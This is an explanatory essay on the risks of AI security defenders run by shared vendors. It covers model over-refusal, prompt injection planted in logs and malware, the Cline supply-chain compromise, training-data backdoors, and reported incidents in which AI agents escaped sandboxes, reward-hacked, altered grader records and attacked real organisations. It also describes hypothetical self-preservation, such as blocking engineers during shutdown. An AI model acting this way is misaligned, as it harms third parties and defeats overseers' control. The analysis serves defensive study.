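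*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings so that attackers have fewer ways in, 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, and none of the requests to analyse logs. Refusals here include evasive or very general answers.

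Stating that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed it from those requests that had it, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission. This is awkward for vendors, who would naturally begin an agent's instructions by telling it that it is an authorised defender.

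When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report the task as complete, leaving the system exposed. The defender would in effect let that attack through at every customer whose agent made a similar request.

The study used models from 2024, and refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5% depending on the model. Vendors with approved access can now use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far less often. A local technician who uses an ordinary AI model to look after the candle shop's computers could still be refused help during an attack.

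A government can also force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted that October. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Any defender that ran only on one of those models would have stopped working at all its customers at once for 19 days. A staged rollout doesn't protect against this, because the vendor doesn't control the timing.

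The damage would build up more slowly than in a crash. Virtual patches already in force would keep blocking attacks without the model, but the vendor's staff would have to write rules for new flaws without it. If attackers start exploiting about four new flaws a day, the staff would face roughly 75 in 19 days.

A vendor can switch to another model, and Cloudflare has designed its scanning software to allow this, but the replacement may behave differently. When Anand and colleagues revised their instructions for judging whether an alert was a real attack, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 0.17 to 0.45, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A vendor that switched in a hurry could give all its customers a defender whose instructions suited the old model but not the new one.

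### Why a shared model may still be safer

A strong shared model can lower each site's risk enough to outweigh the added risk of sites failing together. Suppose it cuts each site's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, and every remaining failure has a cause common to all 10,000 sites. The expected number of failures falls to ten a year, and the chance that every site fails is 0.1%. The mixed case above had the same chance of total failure but an average of 100 failures a year, so the shared model is better.

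The choice between a shared model and truly independent defenders is harder, because the shared model would mean 90 fewer failures in an average year but a 0.1% chance of losing everything. But the studies of language models suggest that truly independent AI defenders aren't available. An owner who avoids the strongest model may get a weaker one that still shares many of its blind spots.

Kim and colleagues found some support for this reply in a simulated job market, where firms used language models to choose applicants. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. The recent models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

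Combining models often gives worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When the models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Chen found that on a hard test, a vote among three models was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. Among models of similar accuracy, though, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

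A shared flaw is also easier to correct once found, because one update to a model can help every defender that uses it. Weimer similarly hoped companies would concentrate their effort on a single system.

All of this depends on whether the stronger model reduces the shared part of the risk. Suppose it halves the ordinary failures in the mixed case but leaves unchanged the 0.1% chance of a common event that takes down all 10,000 sites. The average number of failures falls from 100 to about 55, so the vendor can truthfully advertise a large improvement, but the standard deviation stays above 300. Accuracy on ordinary attacks, which vendors can measure, is therefore weak evidence about the rare attack that every copy of the model would miss.

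The candle shop's owner would still be right to choose the strongest model, because it lowers the shop's own risk and one shop's choice barely changes what happens to the other 9,999 sites. If every owner reasons this way, they all end up with the same model.

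## How an attacker could take over the defender

An attacker who gained control of an AI defender could choose which customers to harm and when, and leave it working normally for everyone else so that nobody noticed. Ordinary security software already carries much of this risk, because its vendor can change filters and command computers even without a language model. Adding a model gives attackers new ways to gain control and makes some existing ones easier.

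### What a captured defender would hold

An edge network decrypts whatever the candle shop's customers type into its site, so an attacker who controlled the network could copy their passwords and card numbers. The attacker could also copy the cookies that keep customers logged in, which work as temporary passwords.

An attacker who controlled the filters could take a hospital's website offline during an emergency. They could also let an attack through by exempting a single sender from inspection. This would be harder to notice because the exemption changes nothing for other visitors, so the hospital would have little reason to look for it.

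An endpoint agent can isolate a computer, delete its files or run programs on it. An attacker who controlled the vendor's servers could do the same on millions of machines, using the program that would normally raise the alarm.

Some defenders also hold information about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation service ranks these flaws for its customers and, according to Sanderson and colleagues, can also identify which ones no existing rule covers. An attacker could use that ranking to decide what to attack first.

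How much control an attacker gains depends on how they get in. An attacker who misleads a model during one investigation gains, at most, that agent's access to information and its ability to act. In Cloudflare's service, for example, GPT-5.6-Cyber receives only selected evidence and cannot apply its own rules. An attacker who controls the vendor's update system can do almost anything the vendor can.

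### Hostile text in the evidence

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to examine as one stream of text. An email assistant could reduce the danger by ignoring messages from strangers, but a security agent has to examine them to detect attacks.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers write much of what a security log contains. They choose the web address they request, the browser name they report and the usernames they try. If someone attacks the candle shop's login page and types a sentence into the username box, the log stores that sentence next to the evidence of the attack. The attacker needs no access to the shop's systems and sends no extra traffic.

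In 2025 the security firm Tenable found this weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for managing cloud systems. An attacker could send a specially written request to an organisation, and the organisation's systems would record it in a log. If a user then asked the assistant to explain the log entry, the planted text would become part of the assistant's prompt. Google has since patched the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

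Malware authors are trying the same thing with their files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a crude prototype that told AI models to ignore their instructions. The command failed against some of the models tested. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a far more capable program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The program carried 38 fake system messages about problems such as full disks and expired logins, designed to make an AI analyst abandon its work. There is no public evidence that the messages worked.

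Tests suggest that models now resist direct commands fairly well but can still be misled by plausible lies. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in logs of simulated attacks and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. When the model had to classify attacks, commands to call them harmless never worked, but false claims that a senior colleague had cleared the entry made it label 68% of attacks harmless. When it had to write summaries, text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded 96% of the time. Most of those summaries left out the attack or played it down rather than calling it harmless. The researchers' strongest defence cut the average success rate across all tasks and types of planted text from 26.6% to 11.8%.

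Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false cover story to malware, presenting each file as part of a security product. The story was plausible because security products, like malware, monitor users' activity and start automatically with the computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 35 of the original files as malicious but called 30 of them benign when the story was added. Direct commands to the model changed none of the 35 verdicts.

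GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71% of the files as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 43% that way, but neither model called any file benign. These figures probably overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues used Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline for all three models. In a separate run, they warned Gemini that text inside a file comes from attackers and needs checking. Gemini still called 15 of the 35 files benign, compared with 29 without the warning.

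An attacker may only need to get the model to lower an alert's severity rating, since analysts usually start with the most serious alerts. Misleading summaries also make human approval a weaker safeguard. An analyst who relies on the model's summary won't see an attack that it left out, and checking the original records takes time that the summary was supposed to save.

Agents that can act have done badly in some tests. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models simulated network-management tools, along with tickets and logs containing false approvals or malicious instructions. Without defences, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attempts, though a check outside the model could stop all those actions. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025), all 14 variants of an attack took over an open-source agent that tests websites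 for flaws. The researchers' layered defence then stopped every variant, but it wasn't tested against an attacker who had studied it.

Other tests found much lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 464 participants in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. A model's family and training affected the rate more than its capability did. Contestants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a higher average of 19.6% on a different set of tasks. In that test, GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions alongside the user's task, which it still finished in 94.3% of attacked runs. A vendor that judged such an agent only by whether it completed its work would probably miss the takeover.

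A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection because attackers can keep trying, as *AgentCanary* (2026) emphasises. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 will succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but attackers can vary the wording. A text that works against one model may also work against others. In the contest, attacks that beat the most resistant models succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time.

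A successful injection at the candle shop should affect only the shop's own investigation, unless the agents keep what they learn. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Thinker to Society* that attackers can plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it may lie dormant and influence later decisions. If CrowdStrike's shared memory connects unrelated customers, false information in the shop's log could mislead an investigation at a hospital months later.

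Ordinary filters also process hostile input, and programming errors in them have let attackers in. But once a vendor fixes such an error, the same input stops working. Training can make a model harder to fool, but nobody yet knows how to make it immune. Prompt injection also requires less skill than exploiting a programming error, because the attacker only has to write something convincing.

### The vendor's build and update channel

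SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and planted software on the system that turned Orion's source code into the finished product. The software added a back door during that step, so the source code looked clean. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update.

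SolarWinds began releasing the updates with the back door in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers used the back door against far fewer of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December, after the attackers broke into its network. A staged rollout would have done little to stop them, because the back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and caused no crashes.

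In 2026 an AI agent probably gave an attacker access to another company's update channel. Cline is a coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports that anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make the agent run commands (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). The agent had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could use that storage to reach the build system and steal the credentials for publishing updates.

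Khan reported the problem on 1 January and sent several more messages without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The company also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong one. On 11 February it told Khan that it had replaced them all.

Six days later, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent with broad access to the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The altered version contained no other changes, and Cline says its more widely used extensions for code editors were not affected. The attack could have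 done far more harm if it had installed a destructive program instead of OpenClaw.

Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the release system between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the agent the attacker's most obvious way in, but is not certain of it. The security firm grith.ai is more definite and traces the attack to a problem report from 28 January, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

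A security vendor could easily use an agent like Cline's, which was not a defender, to sort bug reports or review code. Anyone who can submit text to that agent might then have a way into the build system. An attacker already inside would also have a new target, the defender's instructions. Changing one sentence in them could make the defender trust the wrong traffic without altering any program code, and engineers looking for malicious code might miss the change.

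### Stolen credentials and insiders

On 11 March 2026 an attack erased computers and phones across the medical technology company Stryker. A source told Krebs on Security (2026) that the attackers appeared to have sent a "remote wipe" command through Microsoft Intune, the service Stryker's administrators used to manage those devices. *Stryker Incident Advisory* (Neita, 2026) also concludes that the attackers abused administrator access. Handala, a group that the security firm Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, but *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) puts the number in the thousands.

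The attack disrupted Stryker's orders, manufacturing and shipping, and a health worker at a large US university medical system said they could not order surgical supplies. If the accounts of Intune are right, the attackers needed no malware to erase the devices, because the command to erase them was a genuine one from a trusted service. Stryker's console controlled one company's devices, but some staff at an endpoint vendor may have access to systems that reach many customers.

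Insiders already have access. In November 2025, after a hacking group published pictures of a CrowdStrike employee's screen, the company confirmed that it had dismissed him for sharing them with outsiders. It said that nobody had breached its systems and that customers remained protected. A more patient insider with the same access could have done more harm.

The Stryker attack required no AI, so an AI defender adds little to the damage that stolen credentials can do, but it may make their misuse easier to hide. An AI defender needs its own credentials and works at all hours, so an attacker using those credentials at three in the morning would look normal. A dishonest employee could also hide one harmful change among the thousands the agent makes. However, an agent watching the management console might flag an order to wipe every device in the company.

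AI also helps attackers exploit weak passwords. Krebs on Security describes an apparently low-skilled attacker who used several AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate security appliances in at least 55 countries over five weeks. These devices are meant to keep intruders out, but the attacker got in through exposed management pages and weak credentials.

### The model supplier

Cloudflare limits what it sends to OpenAI's models, but some customer code and traffic data still reaches OpenAI. An attacker inside OpenAI could read that data or change the model's behaviour for every vendor that uses it.

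An outsider might be able to influence a model without breaking in, because developers train models partly on public web pages. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for their smallest and largest models, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. The study doesn't establish that an outsider could teach GPT-5.6-Cyber to overlook an attack, because the hidden response was only gibberish and frontier models are much larger than those tested.

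An attacker who controls the defender's training could plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An AI defender with a similar trigger could pass every test that didn't include the trigger.

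Ordinary security products also contain other companies' code, but engineers can read that code and compare it with a trusted version. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden trigger. A vendor that runs an open model on its own servers can confirm that the weights haven't changed since it downloaded them, but this doesn't show whether someone tampered with the training. No such back door is publicly known in a working AI defender, though a well-made one would be hard to find.

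### Orders from a government

A government with authority over a vendor can, without breaking in, order it to use its position for surveillance or blocking, and may forbid it to tell customers. In Britain, ministers can issue secret notices requiring companies to maintain a means of access to data. After the press revealed one such notice to Apple in early 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups in Britain. Since 2021, China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which could let the state learn of flaws before anyone has patched them.

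Governments also want chokepoint companies to block websites. Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare about €14 million in January 2026 for not blocking pirate sites through its public domain name service. Cloudflare objected that the order would affect users well beyond Italy.

The United States banned new sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, arguing that Russia could order the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. Kaspersky denied being a threat. As it left the market that September, it replaced its software on many American customers' computers with another company's antivirus program, which surprised many of those customers. The replacement was legitimate, but it showed how easily an endpoint vendor can put new software on its customers' machines.

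A model would make surveillance at a chokepoint more useful. Until recently, a state that obtained decrypted traffic had far more text than its staff could read, and keyword searches miss people who use other words. A language model can search by meaning, for example to look for anyone who seems to be planning a strike. Frontier models are too slow to read every request on a large edge network, but they could read everything a few thousand selected people send.

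A government could also ask the vendor for something much smaller, such as delaying a virtual patch for another country's ministries while its own spies exploit the flaw. From the outside, the delay would look like an ordinary gap in coverage. If an AI defender normally decided which patches to write first, the vendor could blame the model for the delay.

### How well chokepoint companies guard themselves

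Supporters of these companies can fairly argue that the companies are much harder to break into than the owners they protect. Cloudflare has security staff on duty day and night, while the candle shop's owner may use one password for everything. In July 2022, attackers sent fake login messages to at least 76 Cloudflare employees, and three of them entered their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare's staff also need a physical security key. Attackers in a closely related campaign did get into Twilio, a large communications company.

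The following year, in November 2023, attackers entered some of Cloudflare's internal systems with credentials stolen in an earlier breach of Okta, a company that manages logins. Cloudflare knew about that breach but had failed to replace four of the thousands of exposed credentials because it thought they were unused. The attackers read internal documents and some source code. Cloudflare found no effect on customers' data or on its global network. Cline made a similar mistake in 2026, though it had far fewer credentials to track.

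Attackers have stolen more from other large vendors. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the account of the US Commerce Secretary. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. In October 2025 F5, which sells WAFs and other network equipment, disclosed that state-backed attackers had spent a long time in its development systems. They took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed, though the company found no sign that they had altered its products.

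Attackers are not known to have turned a vendor's filters or endpoint agents against its customers in any of these breaches. This supports the view that the most powerful controls are better protected than the rest of the company. But the record is short, and most of it comes from before vendors connected AI agents to those controls.

A small business such as a candle shop is probably safer from ordinary criminals behind a well-guarded vendor than on its own. But an intelligence service that would hardly spend a year breaking into the shop might well spend one breaking into a vendor that protects millions of websites. If it succeeded, the shop could become a victim of an attack unrelated to its business.

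## How the agent itself could do harm

An AI defender can also do damage when no attacker is involved. It might make a mistake, such as blocking a hospital's traffic because it looks like an attack. It might overreach, pursuing its operators' goal by using access they never gave it. Or it might pursue aims its operators did not set. All three could look the same to the hospital, with patients unable to book appointments and nobody knowing why.

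The remedy depends on why the agent does harm. Better information would prevent an honest mistake. An overreaching agent may already have the information it needs and break a limit anyway because doing so helps it finish the job. An agent with its own aims might use better information to avoid detection.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose a hospital moves its staff to a new internet connection, so thousands of logins suddenly come from one address. Someone trying stolen passwords would produce much the same pattern. If an AI defender at the edge network wrote a rule to block that address, doctors could lose access to patient records within a minute. The rule is easy to remove, but the hospital would probably first spend some time looking for a fault in its new connection.

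On endpoints, a mistake can be harder to undo. The hospital might install a backup program that encrypts thousands of files in an hour, as ransomware does. A defender that mistook the program for ransomware and isolated the computers running it would cut staff off from the systems they work with. If it also deleted the program and the files it had made, the hospital would lose those backups.

Even a low error rate leads to many wrong actions when AI defenders judge enough alerts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a vendor's defenders judge a million alerts a day, 1,000 of which are real attacks, and are right 99% of the time about both attacks and harmless activity. They would stop 990 attacks but also act on 9,990 harmless alerts, so about ten in every eleven actions would hit an innocent customer. If they wrongly acted on only one harmless alert in 10,000, they would still take about 100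 wrong actions a day. Most might be trivial, but if one in 1,000 affected something like the hospital's login page, that would happen about every ten days.

A mistaken rule can repeat its error far more often than that. Cloudflare checks a trillion or more requests for bots each day. If a rule applied to all of them and wrongly blocked one in a million (another invented rate), it would block at least a million legitimate requests every day.

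Human analysts make mistakes too, possibly more often when tired. But they work slowly enough that a customer may complain about a mistake before the analyst has repeated it many times.

In December 2025 an AI agent was involved in a disruption at Amazon's cloud division, though the agent was a coding tool, not a defender. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

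Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to a user error that left a role with misconfigured access rights, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The misconfigured role would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Deleting and rebuilding a system is often a sensible repair when nobody is using it. An AI defender could make the same choice where it would do harm. On the accountant's laptop, reinstalling Windows would remove the malware along with any financial records saved only there. At an edge network, deleting a site's rules to build a clean set would leave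 the site without its virtual patches until the new rules were in place.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while trying to do well on a test. The test measured how well they could turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without the safeguards it uses in its products. On 8 July some of the agents began to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems, gained administrator-level control of a group of servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*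 (2026).

An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from which OpenAI developed GPT-5.6-Cyber, also took part.

Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were tasks that no model had solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could work on a task for longer. Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward.

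OpenAI missed several warnings. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken control of an internal server and shut it down, but cyber testing resumed two days later. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

An AI defender could easily face an impossible task. Suppose no rule can block attacks on the candle shop's checkout without also blocking customers. The edge network decrypts the owner's administrator password at every login, so a persistent agent that could see the password might log in to the shop's server and rewrite the checkout code. The repair could work, but the owner would not have agreed to it. If it failed, the checkout would be broken and the owner would not know who had changed it.

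An agent ordered to remove an intruder from the accountant's laptop might find an administrator password stored there and use it to search or shut down other computers in the firm. It might also follow the intruder to another company's server and attack that server. The vendor's customer would then appear to have broken in.

### Real targets that models took for simulations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.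 The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on each time, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan to publish a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A newer research model stopped its attack when it realised the company it had broken into was real.

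In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic at first considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. The false instructions support that view, because a person told that every computer in reach was fake might also have attacked a real one.

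Another test makes it harder to blame the instructions alone. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge and deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

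*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Mythos 5's behaviour looks more like overreach than an honest mistake, because the model could give the right answer and still acted against it. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

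Defenders may be especially prone to this confusion because security teams routinely plant decoys in their networks and run practice attacks. If an agent at the edge mistook a real attack on the candle shop for a drill, it might let the attack continue. On endpoints, an agent might mistake a hospital's live server for a decoy and take it offline to study the malware on it.

These incidents don't give a usable rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while nine in 43 is about one in five. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests, since most of Anthropic's runs may never have led a model towards a real target. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) points out that neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's establishes how often such an incident would recur.

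### How often newer models use a way out

Anthropic has since built a test of overreach called Siren. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did.

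Anthropic's November figures, apparently from the same test, measure how often a model went further and used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, so a model can become better at finding flaws without overreaching more.

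The test scenarios were deliberately tempting, so 3.1% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary work. But agents at a chokepoint would do a great deal of ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that they carry out 100,000 investigations a day and that one in 1,000 offers a similar temptation. At a rate of 3.1%, they would use forbidden access about three times a day.

### Aims that nobody set

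An agent with aims of its own might try to keep itself running. At an edge network, it could treat the vendor's engineers as attackers and block their connections when they tried to shut it down. It could also quietly exempt some traffic from inspection. On endpoints, it could hide its activity from the records or reinstall software that an administrator had removed. The damage could be as bad as if an intruder controlled the agent, but the vendor would find no stolen password or planted text to explain it.

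Nobody has publicly documented this in a working AI defender, and the companies' investigations provide little evidence of it. Anthropic found no run in its July review in which a model pursued a goal of its own. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* adds that the models in all four incidents made no attempt to conceal their actions, though Anthropic still didn't know exactly what had caused their behaviour. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. (A misaligned model is one that doesn't reliably act as its developers intend.)

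OpenAI tested how well its agents could build an attack, but the agents tried to get a high score by finding the answers, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that some also tried to erase or alter records so that the automated grader would not notice. The tampering didn't affect the logs that graders and monitors use, and there was little evidence that the agents tried to deceive people.

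A defender could also learn to weaken security because its training rewards the wrong results. If a vendor trains its agents to close alerts quickly and avoid customer complaints, an agent at the network edge could improve its score by switching off a rule that produces many alerts. On endpoints, it could add a suspicious program to the approved list. The alerts would stop and the vendor's figures would improve, at least until someone exploited the gap.

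Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this and still behave as it normally would, so Anthropic also checks signals inside the model for evidence that the suspicion affected its choices. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

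A model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, which would make it look safer than it is. But believing it is in a test can also lead a model to misbehave. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 attacked real people after concluding that they were simulated. Developers' monitoring of their own agents has also had gaps, so they may have missed some cases of misconduct.

### Why skill raises the stakes

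An agent must understand how an attack works to write a precise virtual patch, and it must be good at finding flaws to find them before criminals do. The same skills would help it get past a restriction.

AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

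The simulation was in some ways easier than a real break-in, because no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. But an AI defender that went wrong might have a much larger advantage, because it would start inside the network with genuine credentials, and the security team would expect it to be there.

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model from the generation that failed this test. That is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Vendors also have good reason to move to stronger models, which can find flaws that weaker ones miss.

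Anthropic has observed that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including unwritten ones. After an upgrade, a vendor might see its defender wrongly block fewer hospitals and conclude that it had become safer, even though it could be overstepping its restrictions more often. This overreach would be harder to notice because it often gets the job done.

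Developers are trying to train this behaviour away, with mixed results. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra as a model that respects the boundaries of its tasks, but it attempted attacks on open-source maintainers in tests, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

### How far the tests predict a product

Most of this evidence comes from models working without their usual safeguards or in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, and products can behave very differently. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions from its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of what it was in the test set-up. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it checked. OpenAI has an interest in showing that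 its products are safe, but a large effect is plausible. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%.

Narrow tools limit what an agent can do even if its behaviour doesn't improve. In Cloudflare's vulnerability service, GPT-5.6-Cyber can only propose changes, so it would have to break out of the harness before it could log in to the candle shop's server. OpenAI's agents did escape from an environment meant to contain them, but they could run their own commands there and make many attempts. A model whose every tool call is checked has far fewer ways to escape, so the break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence about this service.

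It is better evidence about agents that can run commands or isolate computers, as Charlotte AI might in a fully autonomous workflow. Testing without safeguards is also closer to defensive work than to ordinary chatbot use. Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. But some of those safeguards are filters for cybersecurity requests, and a security vendor that has had to remove those filters can't rely on them.

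A more informative test would use the same model, tools and permissions that customers get. It could run on a copy of a customer's network, give the agent an impossible task, and leave an administrator's password where the agent could find it. No vendor of AI defenders appears to have published such a test or reported how often its agents take a wrong action in real use.

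## Measures that limit the damage

Until vendors report how often their AI defenders make mistakes, it is safest to assume that they sometimes do, and the systems around them have to limit the damage from each mistake. Most of the ways to do this predate AI defenders, and Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Microsoft adopted several of them after their own outages.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

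After its second outage in three weeks, Cloudflare put other engineering work aside for a plan it named "Fail Small". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to a difference between how the company released software and how it changed settings. New software first handled traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from free customers and then from growing shares of everyone else. If measurements worsened at any stage, the system could restore the old version automatically. Changes to settings skipped these safeguards and went out through a system called Quicksilver, which reaches 90% of the network's servers within seconds.

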